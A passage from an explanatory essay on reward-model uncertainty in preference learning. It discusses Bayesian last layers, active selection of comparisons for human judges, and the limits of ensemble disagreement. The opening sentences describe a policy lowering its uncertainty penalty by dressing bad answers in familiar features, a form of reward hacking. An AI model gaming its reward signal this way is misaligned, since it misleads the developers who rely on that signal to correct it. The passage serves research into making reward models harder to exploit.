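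Elo-MMR's remedy only partly helps. The deviation computed by a Bayesian last layer depends on an answer's features, not on the verdict the answer would receive. The policy chooses those features, so it can lower its penalty by giving a bad answer familiar ones.

### Asking the judges where it matters

The best reply to these objections is that a developer can use uncertainty to decide where to collect evidence, rather than as a substitute for it. A chess federation has to wait for a returning player to enter a tournament, but a developer can send any answer to a judge at any time.

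The earlier example with lists shows how much the choice of comparisons can matter. Twenty new even comparisons between answers that differ by one unit in lists reduce the deviation of the list-heavy answer from 3.5 to 1.9. The same reduction would take about 2,000 comparisons drawn from the old data, because only one in a hundred of those pairs differed in lists.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. Its procedure uses uncertainty estimates to choose which answers to send for annotation, and it matched or beat fixed methods of building the dataset with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Its two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier work had found such pairs useful for training a policy. Evenly matched pairs are more informative for reducing the reward model's uncertainty,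 other things being equal. Part of the saving may therefore come from choosing good training examples rather than from finding where the reward model is uncertain.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds theoretical support by proving a limit on the number of verdicts its selection method needs. The limit depends on how difficult the particular set of answers is.

But careful selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a two-step rule that first picked prompts where the policy was uncertain and then filtered pairs by the gap in their rewards. With equal budgets and direct preference optimization on the policy's latest answers, random choice was hard to beat. When the candidates already come from the current policy, a random sample contains the kinds of answers on which the reward model needs correction. Selecting by uncertainty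 helps more when most of the available answers are old or ordinary.

It also changes the mix of comparisons. Where the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the data, a reward model trained mainly on puzzling pairs may score common answers less accurately than before, unless the developer gives those overrepresented pairs less weight.

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its members share, so some of the pairs that judges compare should still be chosen at random. If 5% of the policy's answers have a fault that all the reward models miss, about ten of every 100 randomly chosen pairs will include at least one such answer, while pairs chosen only by disagreement might include none.
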